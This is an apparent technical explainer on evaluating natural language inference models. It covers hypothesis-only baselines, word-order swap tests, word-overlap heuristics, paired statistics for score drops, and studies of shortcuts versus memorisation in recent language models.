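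Even a proper hypothesis-only test can miss clues that appear only when the two sentences are combined. Feng and colleagues showed this by hiding one code word in each premise and one in each hypothesis, chosen so that only the combination revealed the label. Real data can contain such clues too. On SNLI, adding the last noun of the premise raised a hypothesis-only BERT from 70.1% to 74.6%. A high hypothesis-only score is a reason to fix the set, but it doesn't prove that a particular model relied on the clues. *Partial-input baselines show that NLI models can ignore context, but they don't* (2022) found that models given both sentences often use the premise correctly even where the hypothesis alone would mislead them.

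3. **Score the fluency of both orders.** A threshold like the one in PAWS removes the worst sentences, but the original can still be slightly more natural than the swap in most pairs. Hsieh and colleagues removed this remaining lean by balancing. For each item they computed the difference in plausibility, and in grammar, between the right caption and the wrong one. If 80 items favoured the right caption by a certain amount and only 30 favoured the wrong one by the same amount, they kept 30 of each. Afterwards, their two text-only programs scored between 49% and 50%, where guessing gives 50%.

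Another option is to keep the implausible sentences in a separate set. *The Dog the Cat Chased Stumped the Model* (2025) has plausible and implausible sentences with the same structure, and makes the implausible ones by giving each noun the verbs that belong to another. The difference between a model's scores on the two sets shows how much it relies on plausibility.

4. **Write some new items.** The published sets have been online for years, and a recent language model may have trained on them. Language models can write new sentences cheaply, but they leave strong clues if they know the label. Proebsting and Poliak (2025), in *Biases in Large Language Model-Elicited Text*, gave three models the instructions that SNLI's workers had received. Hypothesis-only classifiers reached 86–96% on the results, against 72% on SNLI. GPT-4 had used "swimming in a pool" more than 10,000 times, mostly to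 write contradictions.

Reading a sample would not have revealed this, because each pair was fine by itself and the repetition showed only across the whole set. Proebsting and Poliak agreed with 94.3% of GPT-4's labels, slightly more than the 92.7% for SNLI. A safer method is to prompt the model only for premises in which two people could trade places, and have a program build the hypotheses and labels. The model's wording then can't depend on the label.

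## How to read the entailment, contradiction and neutral rates

Nie and colleagues trained seven models on SNLI and tested them on the swap and modifier sets. The models date from 2018 or slightly earlier, and none had the large-scale pretraining that BERT introduced later in 2018.

Two of the seven models are sentence encoders. RSE processes the words in order with recurrent layers, and G-TLSTM groups them into a tree, which it learns to build without training on parses. The other five are co-attention models. DAM, the Decomposable Attention Model, ignores word order, and ESIM is the recurrent model from the first section. S-TLSTM is ESIM with an encoder that follows a dependency parse, and DR-BiLSTM is a variant of ESIM that encodes each sentence using the other as context. DIIN compares each word of one sentence with each word of the other in a grid, then processes the grid like an image.

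The table gives each model's accuracy on SNLI's development set and its prediction rates, all in percent. E, C and N stand for entailment, contradiction and neutral. The correct label is C for every swap and N for every modifier pair.

| Model | SNLI accuracy | E: swaps | E: modifiers | C: swaps | C: modifiers | N: swaps | N: modifiers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RSE | 86.5 | 92.5 | 95.2 | 2.1 | 0.2 | 5.5 | 4.6 |
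| G-TLSTM | 85.9 | 97.2 | 95.9 | 1.2 | 1.2 | 1.5 | 2.9 |
| DAM | 85.0 | 99.7 | 99.9 | 0.3 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.1 |
| ESIM | 88.2 | 96.4 | 85.6 | 2.1 | 9.6 | 1.5 | 4.8 |
| S-TLSTM | 88.1 | 92.1 | 90.4 | 4.4 | 1.1 | 3.5 | 8.5 |
| DIIN | 88.1 | 84.9 | 55.0 | 4.5 | 0.4 | 10.6 | 44.6 |
| DR-BiLSTM | 88.3 | 89.7 | 82.1 | 5.5 | 8.9 | 4.8 | 9.0 |
| Average | 87.2 | 93.2 | 86.3 | 2.9 | 3.1 | 3.9 | 10.6 |

On average, the models labelled 93% of the swaps and 86% of the modifier pairs as entailment, while people did so for 2% and 10%. DIIN lowers the models' average for the modifier pairs, which is about 92% without it.

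### Three models in detail

DAM ignores word order, so it has to give a swapped caption the same label it gives the original caption paired with itself. For nearly every caption, that label is entailment. DAM labels 99.7% of the 971 swaps entailment, all but three. An exception can occur if the model doesn't label the repeated caption entailment, or if the two sentences don't contain exactly the same words. DAM's result is therefore mostly a check on the test set. Anyone building a new set could run an order-blind model on it first, because a good score would mean that some swaps don't contain the same words as their originals.

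**ESIM** processes word order twice, with one recurrent network before it aligns the sentences and another afterwards. It still labelled 96.4% of the swaps as entailment, only 3.3 points fewer than DAM. One likely reason is that ESIM could do well on SNLI with little use of word order. In *Enhanced LSTM for Natural Language Inference*, removing the first recurrent network lowered SNLI test accuracy from 88.0% to 86.3%, and removing the second lowered it to 87.3%.

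ESIM can sometimes use word order. *Interpreting Recurrent and Attention-Based Neural Models* (2018) includes a pair in which the premise describes two people with shirts and four without, and the hypothesis exchanges the numbers. ESIM correctly labelled the pair a contradiction. But one example is weak evidence, since ESIM also labelled 2.1% of the subject-object swaps correctly.

**DIIN** labelled 44.6% of the modifier pairs as neutral, about five times as many as the next best model, but labelled 84.9% of the swaps as entailment. Nie and colleagues suggest this is likely due to its convolutional layers, which scan the grid of word comparisons in three-by-three patches. An adjective usually stands next to its noun, so one patch can cover both. A subject and its object are further apart, and Nie and colleagues describe swaps as requiring "longer-range" dependencies.

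The first half of this explanation fits the design of DIIN, which *Natural Language Inference over Interaction Space* (Gong, Luo and Zhang, 2017) describes. DIIN also receives part-of-speech tags, spelling features and a marker for words that occur in both sentences, and its self-attention layer mixes information between words. But the formulas for these parts contain no word positions. Unless the tagger assigns different tags after a word moves, word order can only enter through the convolutions and the final layer, which takes their output as input.

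The second half is weaker, because distance alone can't prevent DIIN from connecting a subject with an object. Gong and colleagues write that its field of view is large enough to cover all the words. DIIN has three convolutional blocks of eight layers each, and by the end of the second block a single cell draws on a region about 50 words wide. SNLI sentences are cut off at 32 words. Nearby patterns may instead be easier for DIIN to learn.

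Nie and colleagues didn't test either half, and DIIN may have been reacting to something else. Moving an adjective shifts every word between its old and new places by one position, so the matching words no longer line up in the grid. Swapping "a woman" and "a child" leaves all the other words where they were. A control pair could separate the two explanations:

- Premise: A yellow cat sits alone in dry grass.
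- Hypothesis: A yellow cat sits in dry grass alone.

This moves "alone" and shifts three words, but the hypothesis still follows from the premise. If DIIN labelled pairs like this neutral as often as it does the modifier pairs, its 44.6% neutral rate would have little to do with adjectives and nouns.

### What each wrong answer suggests

The word-overlap heuristic predicts **"entailment" on both sets**. The draft in Nie and colleagues' slides suggests that the models, despite their different designs, may all rely on a pattern such as "word overlap suggests entailment". The rates alone can't distinguish a model that follows this heuristic from one that has no access to word order.

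The probabilities behind the labels can show whether word order affected a model's output even when the label stayed the same. Suppose a model gives entailment a probability of 0.97 when the hypothesis repeats the caption. If it also gives exactly 0.97 for the swap, the order had no effect on its output. If it gives 0.70, the order had an effect, but something else, probably the word overlap, outweighed it. The label is "entailment" in both cases, but a model that gives 0.70 is probably closer to getting the swap right.

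A few of these answers may also be reasonable, since one reader in ten chose entailment on the modifier pairs. A model with a 10% entailment rate on those pairs would do as well as people.

**"Neutral" on a swap** may be defensible, as the section on gold labels explains, so it is best to report the rate both ways. Counting neutral as correct raises DIIN's score on the swaps from 4.5% to 15.1%, the highest of the seven models but far below the 98% for people. The conclusion about these models is therefore the same either way.

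If a model labels half the swaps neutral, the verbs could help to interpret the result. If the neutral labels are mostly on verbs such as "look at", where both directions can hold at once, the model is labeling them much as a careful reader would. If they are spread evenly over "look at" and "pull", the model may be labeling any rearrangement of a familiar sentence neutral.

**"Contradiction" on a modifier pair** is harder to defend, and only 2% of readers chose it. ESIM predicted it for 9.6% of the pairs and DR-BiLSTM for 8.9%, while no other model exceeded 1.2%. These two models may tend to predict "contradiction" when a hypothesis differs only slightly from the premise.

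The swaps support this reading. Both models answered "contradiction" more often on the modifier pairs, where it is wrong, than on the swaps, where it is right:

| Model | "Contradiction" on swaps (correct) | "Contradiction" on modifier pairs (wrong) |
|---|---|---|
| ESIM | 2.1% | 9.6% |
| DR-BiLSTM | 5.5% | 8.9% |
| S-TLSTM | 4.4% | 1.1% |
| DIIN | 4.5% | 0.4% |

DR-BiLSTM scores highest of the seven models on the swaps, but its 5.5% is poor evidence that it can tell who does what to whom. S-TLSTM and DIIN score lower, but their scores are slightly better evidence of this ability. ESIM also wrongly predicts contradiction much more often after training on swaps, as the section on training describes.

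Rearrangements that preserve meaning directly test whether a model predicts contradiction just because the word order changed. For example, "A man and a woman are dancing" entails "A woman and a man are dancing", so a model that labels such pairs contradictions is reacting to the rearrangement itself.

### Why SNLI accuracy is the wrong baseline

ESIM scores 88.2% on SNLI and 2.1% on the swaps. The 86.1-point difference is not a like-for-like comparison, because each label accounts for about a third of SNLI, whereas every swap is a contradiction.

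Accuracy can drop between SNLI and the swaps even when swapping the words has no effect on a program's answers. For example, a program that always answers "entailment" scores about 34% on SNLI and 0% on the swaps.

Comparing accuracy on the same label is fairer. *DR-BiLSTM* (2018) reports SNLI test accuracy by label for ESIM and DR-BiLSTM, and Parikh and colleagues report development accuracy by label for DAM.

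| Model | SNLI contradictions | Swaps | Difference | SNLI neutral pairs | Modifier pairs | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DAM | 85.8% | 0.3% | 85.5 | 83.6% | 0.1% | 83.5 |
| ESIM | 90.0% | 2.1% | 87.9 | 83.7% | 4.8% | 78.9 |
| DR-BiLSTM | 90.5% | 5.5% | 85.0 | 85.1% | 9.0% | 76.1 |

The SNLI figures come from separately trained copies of the models Nie and colleagues tested, so the differences are only approximate. The correction is small for the swaps, but for ESIM on the modifier pairs, plain subtraction gives 83.4 points, which is 4.5 too many.

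Even with the labels matched, the difference doesn't reflect only the effect of the swap. Contradictions in SNLI usually contain words that aren't in the premise, such as "sleeping" when the premise describes a man who is awake, and a model can use those words without using the sentence structure. SNLI contradictions that share most of their words with the premise would be a closer baseline. ESIM's accuracy is 91.2% on all pairs that share more than 70% of their words, but this is a poor substitute because most of those pairs are probably entailments.

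### Comparing each pair with its source

A paired comparison avoids much of this trouble by testing the model on each source pair and its altered version. Sanchez Carmona, Mitchell and Riedel (2018), in *Behavior Analysis of NLI Models*, did this with pairs from SNLI's training set. They swapped a word in the premise with a related word in the hypothesis and labelled the new pairs by hand. For example, "A little girl hugs her brother on a footbridge in a forest" entails "A pair of siblings are on a bridge". Swapping "footbridge" and "bridge" makes the pair neutral, because not every bridge is a footbridge.

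ESIM's accuracy on pairs of this kind fell from 89.8% to 64.8%, and was only 31.5% on those whose correct label had changed. Sanchez Carmona and colleagues use "insensitivity" for a model's tendency to keep its old label after such a change. In a related experiment, they replaced one of two opposites, such as "young" and "elderly", with a word related to the other. The correct label changed for 294 pairs, and ESIM got 131 of them wrong, 100 by keeping its old label.

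Their results also show why the correct label has to change. When they exchanged two opposites, such as "sunset" and "sunrise", a contradiction remained a contradiction, so a model that ignored the exchange would have lost no accuracy. ESIM's small drop in accuracy, from 97.0% to 93.3%, is therefore not evidence that it is robust.

Each swap has two natural partners:

- **The caption repeated.** The correct label changes from entailment to contradiction while the words stay the same. The useful figure is the share of captions for which the model answers "entailment" to the repetition and something else to the swap. For an order-blind model this share is zero.
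- **The contradiction that an SNLI worker wrote for the same caption.** The premise and the correct label stay the same, so the difference in accuracy is a fair drop.

For the second comparison, let $n$ be the number of captions, $b$ the number for which the model gets only the worker's pair right, and $c$ the number for which it gets only the swap right. Captions where it gets both right or both wrong cancel out, so the drop is

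$$d = \frac{b - c}{n}$$

Its standard error, which measures how much $d$ would vary from one random sample of captions to another, is approximately

$$SE = \sqrt{\frac{1}{n}\left(\frac{b + c}{n} - d^2\right)}$$

and the 95% confidence interval is $d \pm 1.96 \times SE$. This is the paired formula that Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, recommends for comparing two models on the same questions, applied here to one model on two versions of each item.

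### An invented example

The model in this example and its scores are invented. It scores 80% on SNLI, with 95% on entailments, 85% on neutral pairs and 60% on contradictions. It gets 486 of the 971 swaps right, or 50%. Subtracting this from the SNLI score gives a drop of 30 points.

Now pair each swap with the worker's contradiction for the same caption:

| | Swap right | Swap wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
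| Worker's pair right | 400 | 183 | 583 |
| Worker's pair wrong | 86 | 302 | 388 |
| Total | 486 | 485 | 971 |

With $b = 183$ and $c = 86$, the drop is

$$d = \frac{183 - 86}{971} = 0.100$$

and the standard error is

$$SE = \sqrt{\frac{1}{971}\left(\frac{269}{971} - 0.100^2\right)} = 0.0166$$

The fair drop is therefore 10.0 points, with a 95% interval from 6.7 to 13.2. The other 20 points arose because the model is bad at contradictions in general. Pairing the answers also reduces the margin of error to 3.3 points, from 4.4 if the two columns were treated as unrelated samples, because it accounts for some captions being harder than others in both versions.

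McNemar's test, which Sanchez Carmona and colleagues used, checks whether $b$ and $c$ differ by more than chance would explain. It computes

$$\chi^2 = \frac{(b - c)^2}{b + c} = \frac{97^2}{269} \approx 35$$

and anything above 3.84 is significant at the usual 5% level.

Nie and colleagues published only the totals for each model, so readers can't calculate $b$ and $c$ from their table. Anyone who reruns the test should save the model's answer to every pair.

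### How certain the rates are

The simplest 95% interval for a single rate is $\hat p \pm 1.96\sqrt{\hat p(1-\hat p)/n}$. It works poorly near 0% and 100%, where most of these rates lie. For DAM's three correct swaps, it runs from −0.04% to 0.7%, even though accuracy can't be negative. If a model got every swap wrong, the interval would have zero width, as if the model's true accuracy were known exactly.

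Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, recommend Bayesian intervals or the Wilson interval, whose formula is in the section on gold labels. On simulated tests with 100 questions, the simple 95% interval contained the true value only 92.5% of the time. The Wilson interval is 0.1% to 0.9% for DAM's score on the swaps and 1.3% to 3.2% for ESIM's.

All these intervals assume that the pairs are independent, which is doubtful when one rule produced them all. A model that gets the swap of "A man is riding a horse" right will probably also get the swap of "A girl is riding a pony" right, and a model that gets one wrong will probably get both wrong. Miller shows how to correct for groups of related items, and the correction tripled the standard error on one reading test with several questions per passage. A simpler method is to draw many random samples of whole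 groups and see how much the score varies. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) does this, treating paraphrases of the same question as a group. For swaps, it is sensible to group the pairs by main verb.

Training adds another source of variation. Zhou, Nie and colleagues (2020), in *The Curse of Performance Instability in Analysis Datasets*, trained each of several models ten times, changing only the random seed. Scores on SNLI and MNLI hardly moved, but scores on HANS differed by up to 4 points and scores on a test of numerical reasoning by up to 10. The main cause was that answers to similar items changed together. If $x_i$ is 1 when a training run gets item $i$ right and 0 when it doesn't, the variance of the accuracy across runs is

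$$\mathrm{Var}(\text{accuracy}) = \frac{1}{n^2}\left[\sum_i \mathrm{Var}(x_i) + \sum_{i \neq j} \mathrm{Cov}(x_i, x_j)\right]$$

The second sum is close to zero when the items are independent. On the unstable sets it was much larger than the first, so Zhou and colleagues recommend reporting both.

Adjusted for the size of the sets, BERT and the other pretrained models were roughly 7 to 18 times as unstable on HANS as on MNLI, but ESIM was no less stable on HANS. The comparison did not include the swap set. Still, an interval based on 971 pairs accounts only for variation from the choice of captions, so the result of a second training run could fall outside it.

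None of this threatens the main result, because no plausible error turns 93% into 2%, but it does matter for ranking the models. Seven models allow 21 comparisons, and at the 5% level about one of them would look significant by chance even if all the models were equally good. Mandujano Reyes (2026), in *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation*, finds that claims about rank hold up only after comparing the models question by question and correcting for the number of comparisons. The Python library *evalci* (2026) does both. DIIN's lead on the modifier pairs is large enough to remain significant after any such correction, but the difference between its 4.5% and S-TLSTM's 4.4% on the swaps amounts to only one or two pairs.

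## Why benchmark accuracy hides the failure

ESIM can do well on SNLI and still fail on subject-object swaps because SNLI's crowd workers seldom wrote pairs that share nearly all their words but aren't entailments.

### How often the overlap shortcut fails

Dasgupta and colleagues ranked the pairs in SNLI by the share of words that premise and hypothesis have in common, then counted the labels of the top-ranked pairs.

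| SNLI pairs | Entailment | Neutral | Contradiction |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 33.4% | 33.3% | 33.3% |
| 10,000 with the most overlap | 39.5% | 35.7% | 24.8% |
| 1,000 with the most overlap | 50.8% | 40.7% | 8.5% |

Contradictions with high word overlap are rare in SNLI because a worker who needs a false caption usually invents a new activity. A typical example pairs "Several people are trying to climb a ladder in a tree" with "People are watching a ball game." A model trained on SNLI can therefore learn that high overlap almost rules out contradiction, but contradiction is the intended label for every pair in the swap set.

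Only about half of the 1,000 pairs with the most word overlap are labeled "entailment", so the word-overlap heuristic looks weaker here than one might expect. However, the ranking doesn't require every word to match, and many of the neutral hypotheses probably add a detail that the premise lacks.

The evidence from MNLI is cleaner because it covers only complete overlap. A common measure, which *Looking at the Overlooked* (2022) defines, is the share of the hypothesis's words that also occur in the premise:

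$$\text{overlap} = \frac{|h \cap p|}{|h|}$$

McCoy and colleagues searched MNLI's training set for pairs on which this share is 1. They found 2,158 that support the word-overlap heuristic and 261 that contradict it. A model that answers "entailment" on all of them is right in

$$\frac{2158}{2158 + 261} = 89.2\%$$

of cases. ESIM's accuracy on MNLI as a whole is about 76%, so the heuristic is more reliable on these pairs than the model is on average, and training gives the model little reason to abandon it.

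The 261 exceptions are also a tiny part of the 392,702 training pairs. A test set of 10,000 pairs with the same proportions would contain about seven of them, and a model that always followed the heuristic would lose less than a tenth of a percentage point of accuracy by getting them wrong.

Even these exceptions don't all require a model to use word order. In 133 of them, the premise contains a negation that the hypothesis drops, as in "I don't care" and "I care". A model can label those correctly with a second shortcut, answering "contradiction" when only the premise is negated. That leaves 128 pairs, or about one in 3,000. One of them is a natural swap, with the premise "A subcategory of accuracy is consistency" and the hypothesis "Accuracy is a subcategory of consistency."

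McCoy and colleagues conjecture that any crowdsourced inference dataset will have this imbalance, since MNLI has it despite its varied genres. Newer datasets still need checking for it. *SEA-NLI* tests a rule that uses only the amount of overlap, predicting "entailment" for the highest, "contradiction" for the middle and "neutral" for the lowest. The rule scored 57% on the unfiltered data and 40% on the filtered hard set. Neutral pairs had the least overlap in that dataset, whereas in SNLI contradictions are the rarest label among high-overlap pairs, so dataset builders can't assume that the same rule will work on other datasets.

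Some of the imbalance comes from language itself. In *Experimentally measuring the redundancy of grammatical cues in transitive clauses*, Mahowald, Diachek and colleagues (2022) took verbs with their subjects and objects from natural sentences, put the two nouns in random order, and asked people which one performed the action. English speakers chose correctly about 89% of the time. Given "chewed", "bone" and "dog", for example, people can tell without grammar that the dog did the chewing. Mahowald and colleagues conclude that people need grammatical cues such as word order to identify who did what in at most 10–15% of natural sentences. These include sentences about one person interacting with another, such as "Ray helped Lu."

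So even if its annotators had no bad habits, a dataset of natural sentences would contain few pairs whose label depends on who did what, unless someone added them deliberately.

### Taking the word order away

Nie and colleagues measured how much benchmark accuracy depends on word order by training models without it. They replaced the recurrent layers of three models with fully connected layers, which made them behave much like bag-of-words models. In a separate experiment, they kept the recurrent layers but shuffled the words of the training sentences, then tested the models on normal sentences. The table shows percent accuracy on the development sets.

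| Model | SNLI: original | SNLI: order-blind layers | SNLI: shuffled training | MNLI matched: original | MNLI matched: order-blind layers | MNLI matched: shuffled training |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RSE | 86.47 | 85.02 | not run | 72.80 | 70.02 | not run |
| ESIM | 88.17 | 82.37 | 86.79 | 76.16 | 68.98 | 73.70 |
| DR-BiLSTM | 88.28 | 82.81 | 86.90 | 76.90 | 70.11 | 73.27 |

ESIM loses 5.8 points on SNLI when its recurrent layers are replaced with fully connected ones, but only 1.4 points when it is trained on shuffled words. This is probably because recurrent layers pass information between words even when the words are shuffled, so the vector for "dog" can still reflect that "sleeping" appears somewhere in the sentence. Fully connected layers lose this information as well as the word order. If this is right, the 1.4-point drop is closer to how much word order itself contributes to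 accuracy on SNLI.

DAM's accuracy of 85.0% supports this reading, since it is 2.6 points higher than that of the order-blind ESIM. Part of ESIM's drop in accuracy therefore seems to come from removing layers that the rest of the model relies on. On MNLI, training on shuffled text lowers the two models' accuracy by 2.5 and 3.6 points, so word order matters somewhat more there, but still not much.

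These experiments show what the benchmarks require, but not what the original models do. An ESIM trained on normal sentences might use word order whenever it helps, and its SNLI score couldn't show whether it does.

Pretraining doesn't change the picture for SNLI. Ethayarajh, Choi and Swayamdipta (2021), in *Understanding Dataset Difficulty with V-Usable Information*, fine-tuned one copy of BERT on the sentence pairs and another on blank inputs. For a pair $x$ with gold label $y$, they computed how much the text raises the probability of the right label, in bits:

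$$\mathrm{PVI}(x \to y) = \log_2 g'[x](y) - \log_2 g[\varnothing](y)$$

Here $g'$ is the copy that receives the text and $g$ is the copy that receives nothing. With three equally common labels, $g$ gives each a probability of about one third, so the text can add at most about $\log_2 3 = 1.58$ bits. A second measurement used the same text with its words shuffled in both training and testing.

| SNLI label | Normal order | Shuffled | Share kept |
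|---|---|---|---|
| Entailment | 1.188 bits | 1.130 bits | 95% |
| Neutral | 1.064 bits | 0.984 bits | 92% |
| Contradiction | 1.309 bits | 1.224 bits | 94% |

BERT can process word order, but word order adds only 5–8% to the information it can use to predict an SNLI label. GPT-2, DistilBERT and BART also get most of their usable information from the words alone.

In *UnNatural Language Inference*, Sinha, Parthasarathi and colleagues (2021) trained models on normal sentences and shuffled only the test pairs. They randomly reordered each pair 100 times, leaving no word in its original position. RoBERTa gave the correct label to 71% of the reorderings of MNLI pairs it had originally answered correctly. A model that ignored word order would have given the correct label to 100% of them.

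Their headline result is that RoBERTa correctly labels at least one reordering of 98.7% of MNLI pairs. This is less impressive than it sounds, because a program that picked one of three labels at random would almost certainly be right at least once in 100 attempts. RoBERTa gave its answers high probability, so it wasn't guessing at random, but the 71% figure is much stronger evidence.

Sinha and colleagues also gave two experts 200 shuffled pairs, chosen because RoBERTa had labelled them all correctly. The experts labelled 58% and 38% of them correctly. The size of the gap means little, because the selection guaranteed RoBERTa a perfect score.

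In their most useful experiment for judging the benchmark, they trained another RoBERTa to be as unsure as possible about shuffled pairs. The share of MNLI pairs with at least one correctly labelled reordering fell from 98.4% to 32.8%, while accuracy on the original pairs went from 90.5% to 90.8%. The two models treat shuffled sentences in nearly opposite ways, but their benchmark scores are too close to tell them apart.

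A correct label on a shuffled pair doesn't prove that the model ignored order, though. *How Order-Sensitive Are LLMs?* (2026) reports that language models given scrambled expressions often produce the right meaning without restoring the exact order. A model might be working out the most likely original sentence, as people do with "chewed", "bone" and "dog". Either way, the benchmark doesn't show whether the model can use word order, because the label was available without it. But this reconstruction fails on a swap whenever the sentence uses the less likely order.

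### Finding the pairs that words alone get wrong

Nie and colleagues looked for a remedy in the existing data. If most SNLI pairs can be solved from their words alone, researchers can filter those pairs out and score models on the rest. The procedure has three steps.

**1. Train a word-only classifier.** For each pair $x$, build a list $v$ of ones and zeros that records which words occur in the premise, which occur in the hypothesis, and which word pairs occur with one word in each sentence. Use only nouns, verbs, adjectives and adverbs. The classifier learns a set of weights $w_c$ for each label $c$ and turns the weighted sums into probabilities:

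$$p(c \mid x) = \frac{\exp(w_c^\top v)}{\sum_{c'} \exp(w_{c'}^\top v)}$$

**2. Compute the lexically misleading score.** This is the highest probability that the classifier gives to a wrong label, where $c^*$ is the gold label:

$$f_{LMS}(x, c^*) = \max_{c \neq c^*} p(c \mid x)$$

**3. Keep the pairs above a threshold.** From a test set $D$, select

$$CS_\lambda = \{(x, c^*) \in D : f_{LMS}(x, c^*) \geq \lambda\}$$

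With $\lambda = 0$ this is the whole test set, while $\lambda = 0.95$ leaves only 148 pairs of SNLI's development set. Nie and colleagues chose 0.7, which leaves 999 pairs, roughly a tenth of the set.

The threshold is high in order to select the pairs most likely to require sentence structure to label correctly. A classifier that has rarely seen the words in a pair tends to spread its probability over the labels, so its mistakes on such pairs reflect a small vocabulary. When it is confidently wrong, the words gave it plenty of evidence for the wrong label.

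**A pair that the filter removes.** The premise is "We can't not go to sleep" and the hypothesis is "We have to go to sleep." A linguist would call this a test of double negation. Its lexically misleading score is 0.2376, so neither wrong label has a probability above 0.2376, and the correct label, entailment, has at least

$$1 - 2 \times 0.2376 = 0.5248$$

The word-only classifier labels the pair correctly without combining "can't" with "not", so a correct label is not evidence that a model can process double negation. Any threshold above 0.2376 excludes the pair.

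Solving one pair in the 0.7 set depends on recognising that "not standing" and "sitting" describe the same state. The word "not" and the combination of "standing" and "sitting" both point to contradiction. Suppose that the weighted sums are 0.2 for entailment, −0.2 for neutral and 2.1 for contradiction (these numbers are invented). The probabilities are then 0.12, 0.08 and 0.80. If the gold label is entailment, the score is 0.80 and the pair stays in the set.

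| | Whole SNLI development set | $\lambda = 0.7$ (999 pairs) |
|---|---|---|
| ESIM | 88.17% | 55.28% |
| ESIM, shuffled training | 86.79% | 45.49% |
| ESIM, order-blind layers | 82.37% | 40.49% |
| S-TLSTM | 88.10% | 57.51% |
| DIIN | 88.08% | 57.17% |
| Always the most frequent label | 33.82% | 43.27% |
| People | 88.32% | 80.76% |

The gap between ESIM and its order-blind version widens from 5.8 points to 14.8, and the order-blind version does worse than always choosing the most frequent label. At the same threshold on MNLI's matched set, ESIM scores 48.3%, the order-blind version 30.3% and people 86.5%.

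Some of this widening comes from how the pairs were selected. Nie and colleagues chose them because one word-only model had failed on them, and other models that rely on words will tend to fail on the same pairs. Still, ESIM's accuracy falls less than that of its two restricted versions, so it must be using information in the sentences that they can't.

The comparison between designs is weaker. S-TLSTM scores higher than ESIM, and Nie and colleagues take this as a sign that its parse tree helps. The 2.2-point difference on SNLI is about 22 pairs, and a single score on this set has a standard error of 1.6 points. S-TLSTM also leads on both MNLI sets, but by only 0.6 points on one of them.

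Nie and colleagues describe the subset as an analysis tool and advise against using it as a leaderboard, because it is small and noisy. They also admit that their classifier doesn't capture all the information in the words. A pair that misleads the classifier may be easy for a model that understands word meanings better but doesn't understand sentence structure.

Label noise deserves more weight than Nie and colleagues give it. If an annotator mislabelled an ordinary pair, the word-only classifier will confidently predict the correct label, and the filter will select the pair as "misleading". Ethayarajh and colleagues found that some of the SNLI pairs hardest for BERT are mislabelled. The human figures also fit this explanation. Nie and colleagues estimated them by comparing one annotator's label with the gold label, and agreement on SNLI falls by almost eight points in the subset. They expect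 the true human ceiling to be much higher.

The subset of misleading pairs and the swap set measure different things. ESIM gets 55% of the misleading pairs right but almost none of the swaps, presumably because the misleading pairs involve many kinds of structure and some can be solved without using structure. The misleading pairs have the advantage of being written by people, but a wrong answer on a swap has far fewer possible causes.

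### Shortcuts or memory in the models of 2026

A large language model may also score high because MNLI's test pairs were in its pretraining data. In *Shortcuts or Memorisation?*, Talman and Chatzikyriakidis (2026) tried to distinguish memorisation from the use of shortcuts by damaging the test sentences and recording which pairs the models could still solve.

The method comes from earlier work on fine-tuned models. *NLI Data Sanity Check* (2021) removed whole classes of words from MNLI, and *How Does Data Corruption Affect Natural Language Understanding Models?* (2022) extended this to other tasks. Without its nouns, "A woman is pulling a child on a sled" becomes "A is pulling a on a." In the 2022 experiments, RoBERTa scored 87.9% on MNLI after normal training and still 85.6% after training on sentences without nouns. When only the test sentences lacked nouns, it scored 72.8%.

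Talman and Chatzikyriakidis ran eight language models on MNLI and on ANLI (Adversarial NLI), whose writers had to produce hypotheses that fooled strong models. ANLI should therefore contain fewer easy cues. To compare models with different starting points, they computed the share of above-chance performance that survives the damage:

$$R = 100 \times \frac{s_{\text{damaged}} - c}{s_{\text{clean}} - c}$$

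where $s$ is accuracy and $c$ is the accuracy of guessing. Qwen3.8-27B, for example, scores 88.9% on MNLI and 68.5% without nouns. With chance at 33.3%, it keeps 35.2 of its 55.6 points above chance, so $R = 63$.

Damaged input also pushes the models towards a single label. When the nouns were removed, Muse Glimmer 30B gave the same label to 96% of MNLI pairs. Where the models' answer scores were available, Talman and Chatzikyriakidis corrected for this by subtracting each label's average score before choosing the highest. DeepSeek-V4-Pro keeps 49% with this correction and would appear to keep only 22% without it.

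| Model | MNLI, no nouns | ANLI, no nouns | MNLI, shuffled | ANLI, shuffled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.8-27B | 63 | 29 | 46 | 15 |
| OLMo 3 32B | 70 | 19 | 52 | 2 |
| OLMo 3 7B | 68 | 14 | 52 | 2 |
| Muse Glimmer 30B | 47 | 25 | 32 | 18 |
| GPT-4o | 56 | 26 | 46 | 26 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 49 | 25 | 42 | 21 |
| Mistral Large 3 (uncorrected) | 36 | 23 | not reported | not reported |
| Grok 4.7 (uncorrected) | 43 | 38 | not reported | not reported |

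*Values of R in percent. ANLI figures are averages over its three rounds.*

Every model retains more of its performance on MNLI than on ANLI. RoBERTa, for example, retains 72% on MNLI and 24% on ANLI. The two sizes of OLMo hardly differ. The gap between tasks nearly disappears for Grok 4.7, the only one of the eight models that reasoned before answering, but that result comes from one model on 400 pairs per task.

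Shuffling lowers these models' accuracy much more than it lowered BERT's in the SNLI experiment. OLMo 3 32B's 52% corresponds to an accuracy of about 62% on shuffled MNLI, down from 89%. The comparison isn't quite fair, since BERT had trained on shuffled text and these models had not. Even so, a model can get well over half of MNLI right with the words in random order, while the OLMo models fall almost to chance on shuffled ANLI.

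Memorisation does not seem to explain the results. If it did, damaging a pair should reduce accuracy less when its text appeared in the training data. OLMo's developers publish its pretraining data, so Talman and Chatzikyriakidis could search an earlier version of it for 13-word stretches from the premises. They found matches for 72% of the premises in ANLI's first round and only 21% of MNLI's, although the models do worse on damaged ANLI pairs than on damaged MNLI pairs. ANLI's early rounds use Wikipedia passages, so these matches show exposure to the source text, not to the test pairs. The researchers also compared premises with and without matches across the four open-weight models. Seven of the 80 comparisons had a confidence interval that excluded zero, with differences in both directions, and chance would produce about four.

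The researchers trained a simple classifier on MNLI hypotheses alone and split the test pairs by whether it classified them correctly. When they removed the nouns, Qwen and the two OLMo models lost 2.0 to 7.5 points less accuracy on the pairs the classifier got right than on the rest. When they kept only nouns and verbs, these models lost more accuracy on the pairs the classifier got right. This reversal fits well with the models relying on shortcuts, because keeping only nouns and verbs deletes "not", "no" and "never", the strongest cues in MNLI's hypotheses. The other five models showed the pattern inconsistently or not at all.

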